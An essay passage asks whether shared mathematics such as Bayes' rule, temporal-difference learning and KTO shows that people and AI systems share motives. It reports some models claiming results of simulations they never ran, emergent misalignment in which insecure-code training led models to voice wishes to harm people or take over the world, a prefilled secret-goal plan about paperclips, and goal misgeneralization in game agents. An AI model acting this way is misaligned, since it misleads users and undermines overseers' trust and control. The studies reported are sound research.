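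Falck and colleagues tested whether language models update in a Bayesian way by giving them three kinds of data and having them generate more. They tried six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. After seeing 50 coin-like outcomes, most models passed the main test when they generated 25 more, but the models failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with data on invented patients who might have a symptom and a disease. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they saw more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

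The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look. A model with a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step will make at least one in 22 percent of 25-step sequences and 63 percent of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on shorter sequences. The failures with the bell curve are harder to explain this way, because there the models generated only half as many numbers as they had seen.

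Even if a model had passed the test, the result would have revealed little about its prior. In the coin task, Falck and colleagues calculated the range of results to expect from a Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely. The range was practically the same for a Bayesian who began by expecting heads about one time in twelve.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a model's prediction may depend on the order of the examples, but the average over all orders can still be Bayesian. A Bayesian's prediction would not depend on the order if the order carried no information. A model that answered 0.5 for half the orders and 0.7 for the rest would match a Bayesian answer of 0.6 on average, but not in any single conversation. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems coordinating several AI models should follow Bayes' rule,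 attributes the conflicting results partly to the mix of pretraining text and partly to prompt design.

### Models that do the calculation

Newer models can reason in writing before they answer, which makes a large difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this effect using invented worlds with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. They told each model the prior probability of every class and exactly how the experiments worked. The model then chose experiments, saw the results, and gave the probability of each class.

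Without written reasoning, all five models tested did badly. By the end, the average probability they gave the right protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that had chosen its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With written reasoning, three of these models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

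In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so a solver has to simulate the experiments many times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on this version with reasoning alone. Models identified the need for a simulation, but some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal Bayesian.

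Consistency across conversations was worse. In one conversation, a model might give a film a 30 percent chance of being rated at least 95, and in another, a 20 percent chance of being rated at least 90. These can't both be right, since any film that reaches 95 has also reached 90. In separate conversations, models usually broke the laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini did so in 10 percent of them and Google's smaller Gemma 4 in one out of 30. A person who forgot every conversation might have similar trouble, but people normally carry their beliefs from one conversation to the next.

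On problems with explicit probabilities, these models seem to come closer to Bayes' rule than many experts do. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of a blood test for a cancer that 0.5 percent of patients have. The test detects 99.5 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only a 33 percent chance of having cancer, because healthy people so outnumber those with cancer that most positive results are false alarms. The paper reports a study in which only 22 percent of general practitioners could solve a problem of this kind. In another study, 95 out of 100 doctors gave roughly the test's detection rate as the answer, apparently ignoring how rare the disease was.

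The models and the doctors also made different kinds of errors. Arithmetic slips in an otherwise correct calculation suggest a different method from leaving out the prior. But their tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Natural selection follows the same equation

Some things follow Bayes' rule without reasoning at all. The replicator equation is a standard model of natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the share of each type in the next generation:

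new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matched the replicator equation term by term with Bayes' rule. The old share corresponds to the prior, fitness to the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis, average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence, and the new share to the revised probability. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently found the same correspondence.

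Suppose a dish contains equal numbers of two strains of bacteria. In each generation, each bacterium of strain A leaves two descendants and each bacterium of strain B leaves one. Suppose also that a scientist considers two hypotheses equally likely, then observes a result that has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other.

| | Before | Fitness or probability of the evidence | Product | After dividing by the total |
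|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Strain B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

After another generation, strain A makes up 4/5 of the dish. If the scientist repeats the experiment and gets the same result, her probability for hypothesis A also rises to 4/5. The strain's share follows Bayes' rule exactly, although the bacteria don't consider evidence. An exact match with Bayes' rule therefore doesn't show that a system reasons, let alone that it reasons as people do.

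*A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) extends the match beyond a very simple case to populations with mutation, which correspond to a Bayesian tracking something that can change between observations. Harper denies that the connection is just a formal coincidence, because the same geometry of probability distributions underlies both processes. He adds that this geometry needs no biological assumptions. The deeper connection he describes is therefore mathematical and gives no reason to attribute thoughts to a population.

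The equation also doesn't specify what counts as success. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) compares two ways of scoring strategies in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defection takes over when strategies are scored by expected payoff, the usual measure, but cooperation takes over when they are scored by accumulated log-evidence, the measure a Bayesian uses to compare hypotheses.

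### Whether people reason by Bayes' rule

A population of bacteria is an easy case, because nobody thinks it reasons. Psychologists disagree about what the success of Bayesian models of people shows. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that such models should take account of how the mind processes information, as well as analysing the problem in the abstract. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that Bayesian researchers already care a lot about mental processes.

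Bowers and Davis complain that modellers can choose priors to fit almost any result. One of their examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it in 2002 by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly. This prior has more influence on perceived speed when the visual evidence is poor. Later experiments found that fast objects often seem to move faster at low contrast, the opposite of what the model predicted. One of Weiss's co-authors and another researcher responded that their Bayesian model could fit such a result too, with a prior that increases at high speeds.

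Modellers can adjust utilities as well. Football goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they usually jump early. One group of researchers argued that this is optimal, because a goalkeeper also wants to avoid the embarrassment of letting in a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find this plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers only wanted to stop the ball.

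Griffiths and colleagues reply that other kinds of psychological model are just as flexible, and that the assumptions in Bayesian models are at least explicit. Researchers can also measure the priors independently, as in the 2006 study of everyday predictions. Doing so answers the objection, but the objection still applies to models whose priors come from the data they are meant to explain.

Griffiths and colleagues give another reply that bears directly on the comparison with AI. They say that most Bayesian models describe the problem people are solving and its ideal solution, the top level in Marr's scheme, but don't directly describe mental processes. They compare such a model to the theory of aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly but doesn't describe their muscles and bones. A person could get nearly Bayesian answers by remembering past cases and giving more weight to those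 that resemble the present one. The remembered cases serve as the prior and the resemblance serves as the evidence, but the person never multiplies one probability by another.

In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis (2012) object that researchers in practice treat a successful Bayesian model as evidence that people perform optimally. They may be right, but neither side thinks that a good fit alone shows that the mind carries out Bayesian calculations. Anyone who infers that people and language models reason alike because the same Bayesian model fits both therefore claims more than these defenders of Bayesian psychology do.

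Bowers and Davis also say that a mind uses a Bayesian algorithm only if it stores priors as probability distributions, estimates how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and multiplies the two for several hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that any psychologist thinks people do all of this. A language model can carry out these steps by writing and running a Python program for the protein task. A person who relies on remembered cases might give the same answer without calculating it by Bayes' rule.

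### When Bayesians come to agree

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with very different beliefs and apply Bayes' rule to the same growing body of evidence will almost certainly come to make nearly the same predictions, as long as their priors are compatible. Roughly, priors are compatible when neither person rules out anything the other considers possible.

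The two people from the earlier example, who initially gave a coin a 0.10 and a 0.50 probability of being two-headed, had reached 0.47 and 0.89 after three heads. After ten, they would be at 0.991 and 0.999 and would make almost identical predictions about the next toss. But a third person who started at 0 would stay there however many heads came up, and would keep giving heads an even chance.

It is unclear how well people and language models meet these conditions. People learn from their senses as well as from reading, while a language model may have learned mostly from text, and nobody can write down the full prior of either. Shalizi showed that, under certain conditions, a learner whose hypotheses are all wrong comes to favour those closest to the truth.

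In one of Shalizi's examples, a process produces 0s and 1s but never the sequence 010. The learner considers only hypotheses under which every sequence is possible. Its predictions become arbitrarily accurate, yet it always assigns 010 a positive probability. Two systems may likewise make nearly the same predictions while disagreeing about what produces the data.

Blackwell and Dubins also proved agreement only about beliefs. Suppose a doctor and a poisoner have studied the same patient and assign the same probabilities to every outcome. Both think that a small dose of a drug carries a 2 percent risk of death and a large dose a 90 percent risk. The doctor gives survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the small dose has an expected utility of 0.98 and the large one 0.10. The poisoner's utilities are reversed, so his expected utilities are 0.02 and 0.90, and he chooses the large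 dose.

If a blood test shows that the patient is unusually sensitive to the drug, the doctor and the poisoner will raise their estimates of the risk by the same amount. The doctor may then withhold the drug, while the poisoner may decide that a smaller, less suspicious dose will be enough. Further evidence would keep their beliefs in agreement and help each do what they already wanted. Bayes' rule has no term for utility, so applying it correctly can't bring their wishes closer together.

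### Models that represent the world alike

Comparing what happens inside two systems might reveal more than comparing their answers. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the distance between two representations indicates how similarly the network treats the two inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that these distances become more alike across vision models and language models as the models get larger. It proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

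*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and includes the human brain among the systems becoming aligned, but says there is no consensus on what they are converging towards. Others doubt that the convergence is as broad as it seems. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked whether larger models get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. They compared each score with the scores that shuffled data produce by chance.

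*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the trend towards overall similarity disappeared after this correction, but larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. For example, two models might both place a picture of a dog nearest to pictures of a wolf and a fox, but disagree about how much further away a teapot is. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding about overall similarity. They show that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match among a network's many layers, and conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

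*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examines reasoning more directly, in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. It finds that their representations agree mostly in the stages that process the input, before the models reach a decision, and that the agreement is strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. On one overall measure, untrained models with random weights were more similar (0.864) than trained models (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the shared design of the networks. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure needs correcting, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that similar representations alone indicate similar reasoning.

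If people and AI systems turned out to represent the world in the same way, that would be good evidence that they divide it into similar categories, and perhaps that they share many beliefs. It would not show how they use those representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that to understand a language model's representations, we need to know what part they play in how the whole system works. The doctor and the poisoner could have identical representations of the drug and its effects on the body, and we would still have to find out which outcome each was trying to bring about.

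## Does the learning rule decide what is valued?

Bayes' rule changes only a system's beliefs, but a rule for learning from reward changes what the system does. If brains and AI systems both learn by such a rule, they might come to value similar things, though comparing them is only worthwhile if their rules are alike. Shard theorists find the comparison informative, while Byrnes expects what a system values to depend mostly on the innate drives that supply the reward.

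### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence for a shared rule concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, building on psychologists' models of how animals learn. A temporal-difference learner estimates the value of each situation, meaning the discounted total of the reward it expects from then on. After each step, it corrects the estimate in proportion to an error, which *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* defines as follows:

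δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward the learner just received, V(t) is the value of its current situation, V(t + 1) is the value of the next one, and γ is the discount rate. The error is positive when things go better than the learner expected and negative when they go worse.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a monkey gets juice worth 1 a moment later. If γ is 1, the errors are:

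| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of many dopamine neurons in macaques resembles this error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in those experiments fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and a fully expected reward did not change their firing.

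Later researchers intervened on the neurons directly. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a second cue that accompanies the tone, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and others found that rats did learn about the second cue when their dopamine neurons were stimulated. This is good evidence that dopamine helps cause learning.

Dopamine activity only partly matches the equation, however. Many dopamine neurons show other patterns, depending partly on which brain region they connect to. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory didn't predict. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* found that this rise depends on the time between trials, and favours a rival theory in which animals look back from a reward to find its causes.

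In the mouse experiments of *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine began responding to the cue after about 25 trials without a reward, but dipped at the missing reward only after about 107. Under the standard theory, both responses should develop together, although a modified version might allow for the delay. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* poses the most serious challenge to the theory. Researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning, and the rats learned to associate cues with the events that followed, but the cues gained no value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists to either greatly improve the theory or abandon it.

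*Putting desire on a budget* contrasts two views of dopamine, that it teaches an animal what is valuable and that it affects how strongly the animal acts on values it has already learned, and suggests that both are right. If so, dopamine influences motivation from moment to moment, whereas no training error acts on a language model in ordinary use.

### Whether brains use backpropagation

A prediction error shows that something went wrong, but not which of a network's many connections to change. AI developers solve this with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could do the same. In its standard form, backpropagation sends errors back through connections that exactly match the forward ones, and brains have no known way to keep the two sets matched.

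In 2020, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that brains might do something close to backpropagation. Feedback from later layers could nudge the activity of earlier neurons towards a better answer. Each connection could then change according to the difference between the activity with and without the nudge, so the brain would not need to send a separate error signal.

In 2024, Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and others proposed a learning principle that differs from backpropagation. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the network's activity changes as a result. In their account, the neurons first settle into the activity that would give the right output, and the connections then change to preserve it. They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects both to hear water and to smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing,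 but it still smells the salmon. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the next time the bear would also have a weaker expectation of smelling salmon. Under the alternative rule, other connections compensate, and the bear still expects the smell.

This difference affects how quickly and reliably an animal learns, but both rules adjust connections to bring the output closer to a target, and neither determines whether the bear likes salmon. The dispute could therefore be settled either way without showing that brains and AI systems have similar goals.

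A match at one level is also weak evidence of a match at the others. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, argues that human-like behaviour, similarity to the brain and success in engineering are separate achievements. For example, researchers have used artificial networks to predict activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, but the same kind of network misclassifies pictures after changes too small for people to notice. Harvard's *Scanning for similarities between human decision-making, AI algorithm* describes a partial match. Researchers scanned 38 people playing a video game to see whether their brains worked like a Google DeepMind algorithm that reuses solutions to earlier tasks. The players did reuse old solutions, even when better ones were available, and their brain activity reflected this. But the scans showed less evidence that their brains represented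 the features of those solutions, as the algorithm does.

### Trade-offs that people and networks share

People and networks can also respond to training in similar ways. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) studied one such similarity in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). They adapted an experiment in which people learn to sort lines into two categories, A and B. When a simple rule such as "short lines are A" separates the categories, people learn better if they see all the examples of one category before the other, but they learn better from a random mixture when the categories depend on length and angle together.

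An untrained network that learned only by changing its weights did better with the mixture in both cases, because it forgot category A while learning B. Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many related sorting tasks until it could learn in context. That network showed both human patterns. It worked out simple rules from the input, and learned by changing its weights when that failed.

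The two kinds of learning interact. A network that solves a task from its input makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. If each weight change is a tenth of the error, an error of 0.5 changes a weight by 0.05, while an error of 0.02 changes it by only 0.002. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* describes the same trade-off in people, who are more likely to remember how to do a task if they found it hard to get right.

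The learning rule alone didn't produce these similarities. Russin and colleagues deliberately trained the network on tasks that had simple rules and presented examples in blocks, and they attribute its better performance with blocked examples to that training. Existing language models showed the same advantage on another task without this training, so it can also arise in other ways.

None of these trade-offs concerns what a learner wants. The labels in the sorting task were arbitrary. If researchers swapped A and B throughout the experiment, the network would presumably forget, remember and generalise in the same ways but give the opposite answers.

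### Two learners with one rule

We can make the same kind of change to a learner that receives rewards. Suppose two learners use the temporal-difference rule with γ set to 0, so that future value drops out, and correct half of each error:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

Both learners begin by valuing everything at 0, and each then gets juice and approval three times each. The first learner's reward is 1 for juice and 0 for approval. Its value for juice rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while its value for approval stays at 0. The second learner's rewards are reversed, so it ends up valuing approval at 0.875 and juice at 0. If each picks whatever it values more, the first will choose juice and the second will choose approval, although they learned by the same rule.

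Changing the rule makes less difference here. If the first learner corrected only a quarter of each error (a step size of 0.25), it would value juice at about 0.58 after three rewards and would still choose it over approval. The step size affects how quickly the learner's values change, but the rewards determine whether it comes to value juice or approval.

These learners are simpler than any animal or useful AI system. They can value only juice and approval, and each always correctly identifies which one it has received. In a richer environment, many things occur alongside the reward, and the learner could come to pursue any of them.

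### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck.

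They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from an independent replication, in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

In these experiments, the learning rule and the reward for the coin stayed the same. Only the coin's position in training changed, and the agents ended up pursuing different things. So a developer who knows the rule and the reward may not be able to predict what goal an agent will learn.

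Even the parts of one agent can learn different things from the same rewards. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which learned to predict reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another of their games, the agent scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and collecting them took time. The shortage of keys in training explains this apparent hoarding without any human motive. The agent had learned to pursue keys as an end, although they had been only a means of opening chests.

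### Changing only the random seed

Training can produce different results even when the learning rule, rewards and game stay the same. Before training starts, a program uses a number called the random seed to generate the network's initial weights and other random details, such as which levels appear.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, an agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To investigate the cause, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

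In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, then offered each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem. Most had kept their skill at reaching objects. Across the study, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

The explanation is that digital images store colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent could therefore find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents relying on green tended to prefer the green line, while those relying on red tended to prefer the yellow gem. The description "likes yellow things" would have fit both groups' behaviour in training, but it was wrong about what they had learned.

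They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case.

Language models vary in a similar way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the correct answer is no.

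*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up to this work. The versions that failed badly on such questions had largely ignored word order, while the better ones used grammar. The two groups also sat in separate basins of the loss, like valleys with higher ground between them. Once gradient descent has taken a network into one valley, further small steps downhill are unlikely to take it into the other.

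McCoy and colleagues tested how models interpret sentences, not what goals they acquire. But the result makes it harder to infer a system's goal from its training. If chance can determine whether a model takes word order into account, it may also determine which goal a system acquires when several would earn the same reward.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

A small amount of further training can also have effects well beyond the task. In 2025, Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

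*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a variation that changes only the user's request, so that it explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on the same answers with the same learning rule then doesn't make the model misbehave more broadly.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain both results by asking what sort of character would give each answer. A programmer who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious or careless, while one who adds them on request may just be helpful. Similarly, training a model to use old-fashioned bird names can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

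To see how this could work, suppose a model initially assigns a 95 percent probability to writing as a helpful assistant and 5 percent to writing as a malicious one. The helpful assistant has a 1 percent chance of adding a flaw nobody asked for, and the malicious one has a 50 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, one such flaw raises the probability of the malicious character to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72 percent. If the user asked for the flaw and both characters were equally likely to add it, the probability would stay at 5 percent. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that training works like this kind of update, but think the claim is probably too strong.

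Some evidence also comes from inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where Wang and others found a feature that was more active in versions with emergent misalignment. They could increase the misbehaviour by strengthening the feature and reduce it by suppressing the feature. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training that caused the misalignment drew on something the model had already learned from text.

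### Learning from human text

A language model often seems much more like a person than the CoinRun agent does. Both learned by gradient descent, so the learning rule can't explain the difference. A more obvious explanation is that the language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

Marks and colleagues develop this explanation into the persona selection model. To predict the next line of a story or a forum argument, a language model has to represent what the people involved believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI system behaves.

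This would explain some odd behaviour. One of Anthropic's Claude models, while running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's training rewarded any such aim. But paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model could easily have drawn a plausible secret goal from that writing.

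A more direct test is to keep the learning process the same and change the training text. Tice and others added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining data. According to Marks and colleagues, descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, and descriptions of them behaving well made it behave better.

On one view, which Marks and colleagues discuss but do not adopt, the model underlying an AI assistant has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant character only when that serves them. They also consider the less dramatic possibility that if developers rewarded a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

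One of their experiments is hard to fit into the simplest version of the persona account, because the Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue, not answer, a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The same bias appeared across many pairs of tasks, but before post-training the model usually gave heads and tails about equal probability.

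Another objection is that the character itself may be unclear. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most major developers have done little to make the Assistant a coherent person. They want it to be cheerful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and leave the model to work out who would behave like that. If so, asking what a normal person would do may be a poor way to predict what the Assistant will do.

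Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They expect that much longer training after pretraining could give models goals that don't come from any character. Networks can learn to pursue goals without human examples, as game-playing programs have done by playing against themselves. For current assistants, though, human text explains the resemblance to people better than the learning rule does. That text includes villains as well as nurses, so it doesn't determine which people the assistants will resemble.

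### A training formula borrowed from prospect theory

A loss function can contain a formula from human psychology without giving the system that psychology. One example is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. KTO trains language models on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, whereas many other methods need people to compare pairs of answers.

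For each answer, KTO calculates a value v:

Desirable answer: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

Undesirable answer: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

Here r is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give the answer than it was before this training. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's answers in general have shifted, and β controls how quickly the curve levels off. The function σ is the logistic function, and the two λs set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. Training reduces the average of λ − v.

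Suppose β and both λs are 1 and z₀ is 0. At first r is 0, so a desirable answer has a value of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. The loss falls to 0.33 if the model becomes twice as likely to give that answer, and to 0.2 if it becomes four times as likely. The second doubling reduces the loss by less than the first, much as a second $100 adds less value than the first in prospect theory.

The formula is meant to describe the person judging the answers, not the model. The gains and losses are changes in the probability of a piece of text, and the model never receives v as something to enjoy or regret. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies the same loss function to image generators.

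The formula differs from the original even as a description of human judgement. In Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates, a loss of $100 weighs as much as a gain of about $250. Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights for desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D and λ_U, to 1 by default, which removes this asymmetry. They recommend changing the weights when the training data are unbalanced. For example, with ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, they would make λ_D between 10 and 15 times λ_U. This ratio corrects for the mix of examples and does not measure the model's own attitude to losses.

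The formula affects what the model learns. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with one of a different shape, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 11 percentage points. They also proved that two popular training methods, DPO and PPO-Clip, belong to the same broad family of losses. A follow-up method, humanline, adds a model of how people distort probabilities. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that with humanline, training on a fixed set of answers matched the results of a more resource-intensive method. The researchers say prospect theory is only one possible explanation for this success.

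The marks on the answers still determine what KTO rewards. If a developer marked cautious financial advice as desirable and reckless advice as undesirable, KTO would make the model more cautious, and swapping the marks would make it more reckless under the same formula. To find out whether a model trained with KTO is itself averse to losses, researchers would have to offer it gambles, such as an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, and compare its choices with those of a model that learned from the same answers by a different method.

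## The assumptions that would make the inference sound

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and a model trained with KTO turned down the same gambles that most people turn down. The model might dislike losses as people do, but the match alone wouldn't establish that. Neuroscientists face the same problem when an artificial network behaves like a person or its internal activity resembles the brain activity recorded in a scan.

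### A fallacy and its limits

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning they find in much of this research:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with such data.
3. So this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first one. If it were true, a model that failed to do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Yet when a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon because of pixel changes that people can't see, researchers say the network needs different training or a different design, and they don't withdraw the correlations they have reported.

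Guest and Martin think the correct premise is the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring from that premise and a correlation that the model does what humans do is a fallacy known as affirming the consequent. If it rained last night, the street will be wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

Two mantelpiece clocks can look the same and both show the time, even though one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. Someone who had opened only the clockwork one would be wrong to conclude that the other needs winding. The argument from shared mathematics to shared motives has the same flaw. The equations that describe people would probably also describe an AI system with human motives, but they may describe systems with other motives or none as well.

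Guest and Martin explain in a footnote that they use deductive logic to represent arguments they found in the literature, and that they don't recommend applying its rules to inductive problems, where evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. They also note that inference to the best explanation, which they recommend, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. So a shared formalism could still be evidence of shared motives, but the evidence is weaker the more often the formalism would fit a system without those motives.

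### Putting the evidence into numbers

Neuroscientists have tried to measure the strength of a similar inference, called reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that the person is using a certain mental process. Poldrack (2008) grants that this affirms the consequent, since most regions respond to more than one process, but argues that it can still be informative and that researchers can use Bayes' theorem to measure how informative it is.

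*Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) describes Poldrack's earlier calculation for Broca's area, a region with a well-known role in language. Using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, he found a Bayes factor of 2.3, so activity in the region multiplies the odds of a language process by 2.3. He considered this a fairly weak gain in confidence.

The same method works for motives. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems share a certain human motive, a prior probability of 0.20. A formalism fits 190 of the 200 systems with the motive (95 percent) and 720 of the 800 without it (90 percent). Of the 910 systems it fits, 190 have the motive, so a fit raises the probability only from 0.20 to about 0.21. Now suppose that 160 of the systems with the motive (80 percent) pass a stricter test, but only 80 of the others (10 percent) do. Of the 240 systems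 that pass, 160 have the motive, so passing raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.67.

| | Formalism | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the motive | 95% | 80% |
| Success rate without the motive | 90% | 10% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.06 | 8 |
| Probability of the motive after a success | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the motive after a failure | 0.11 | 0.05 |
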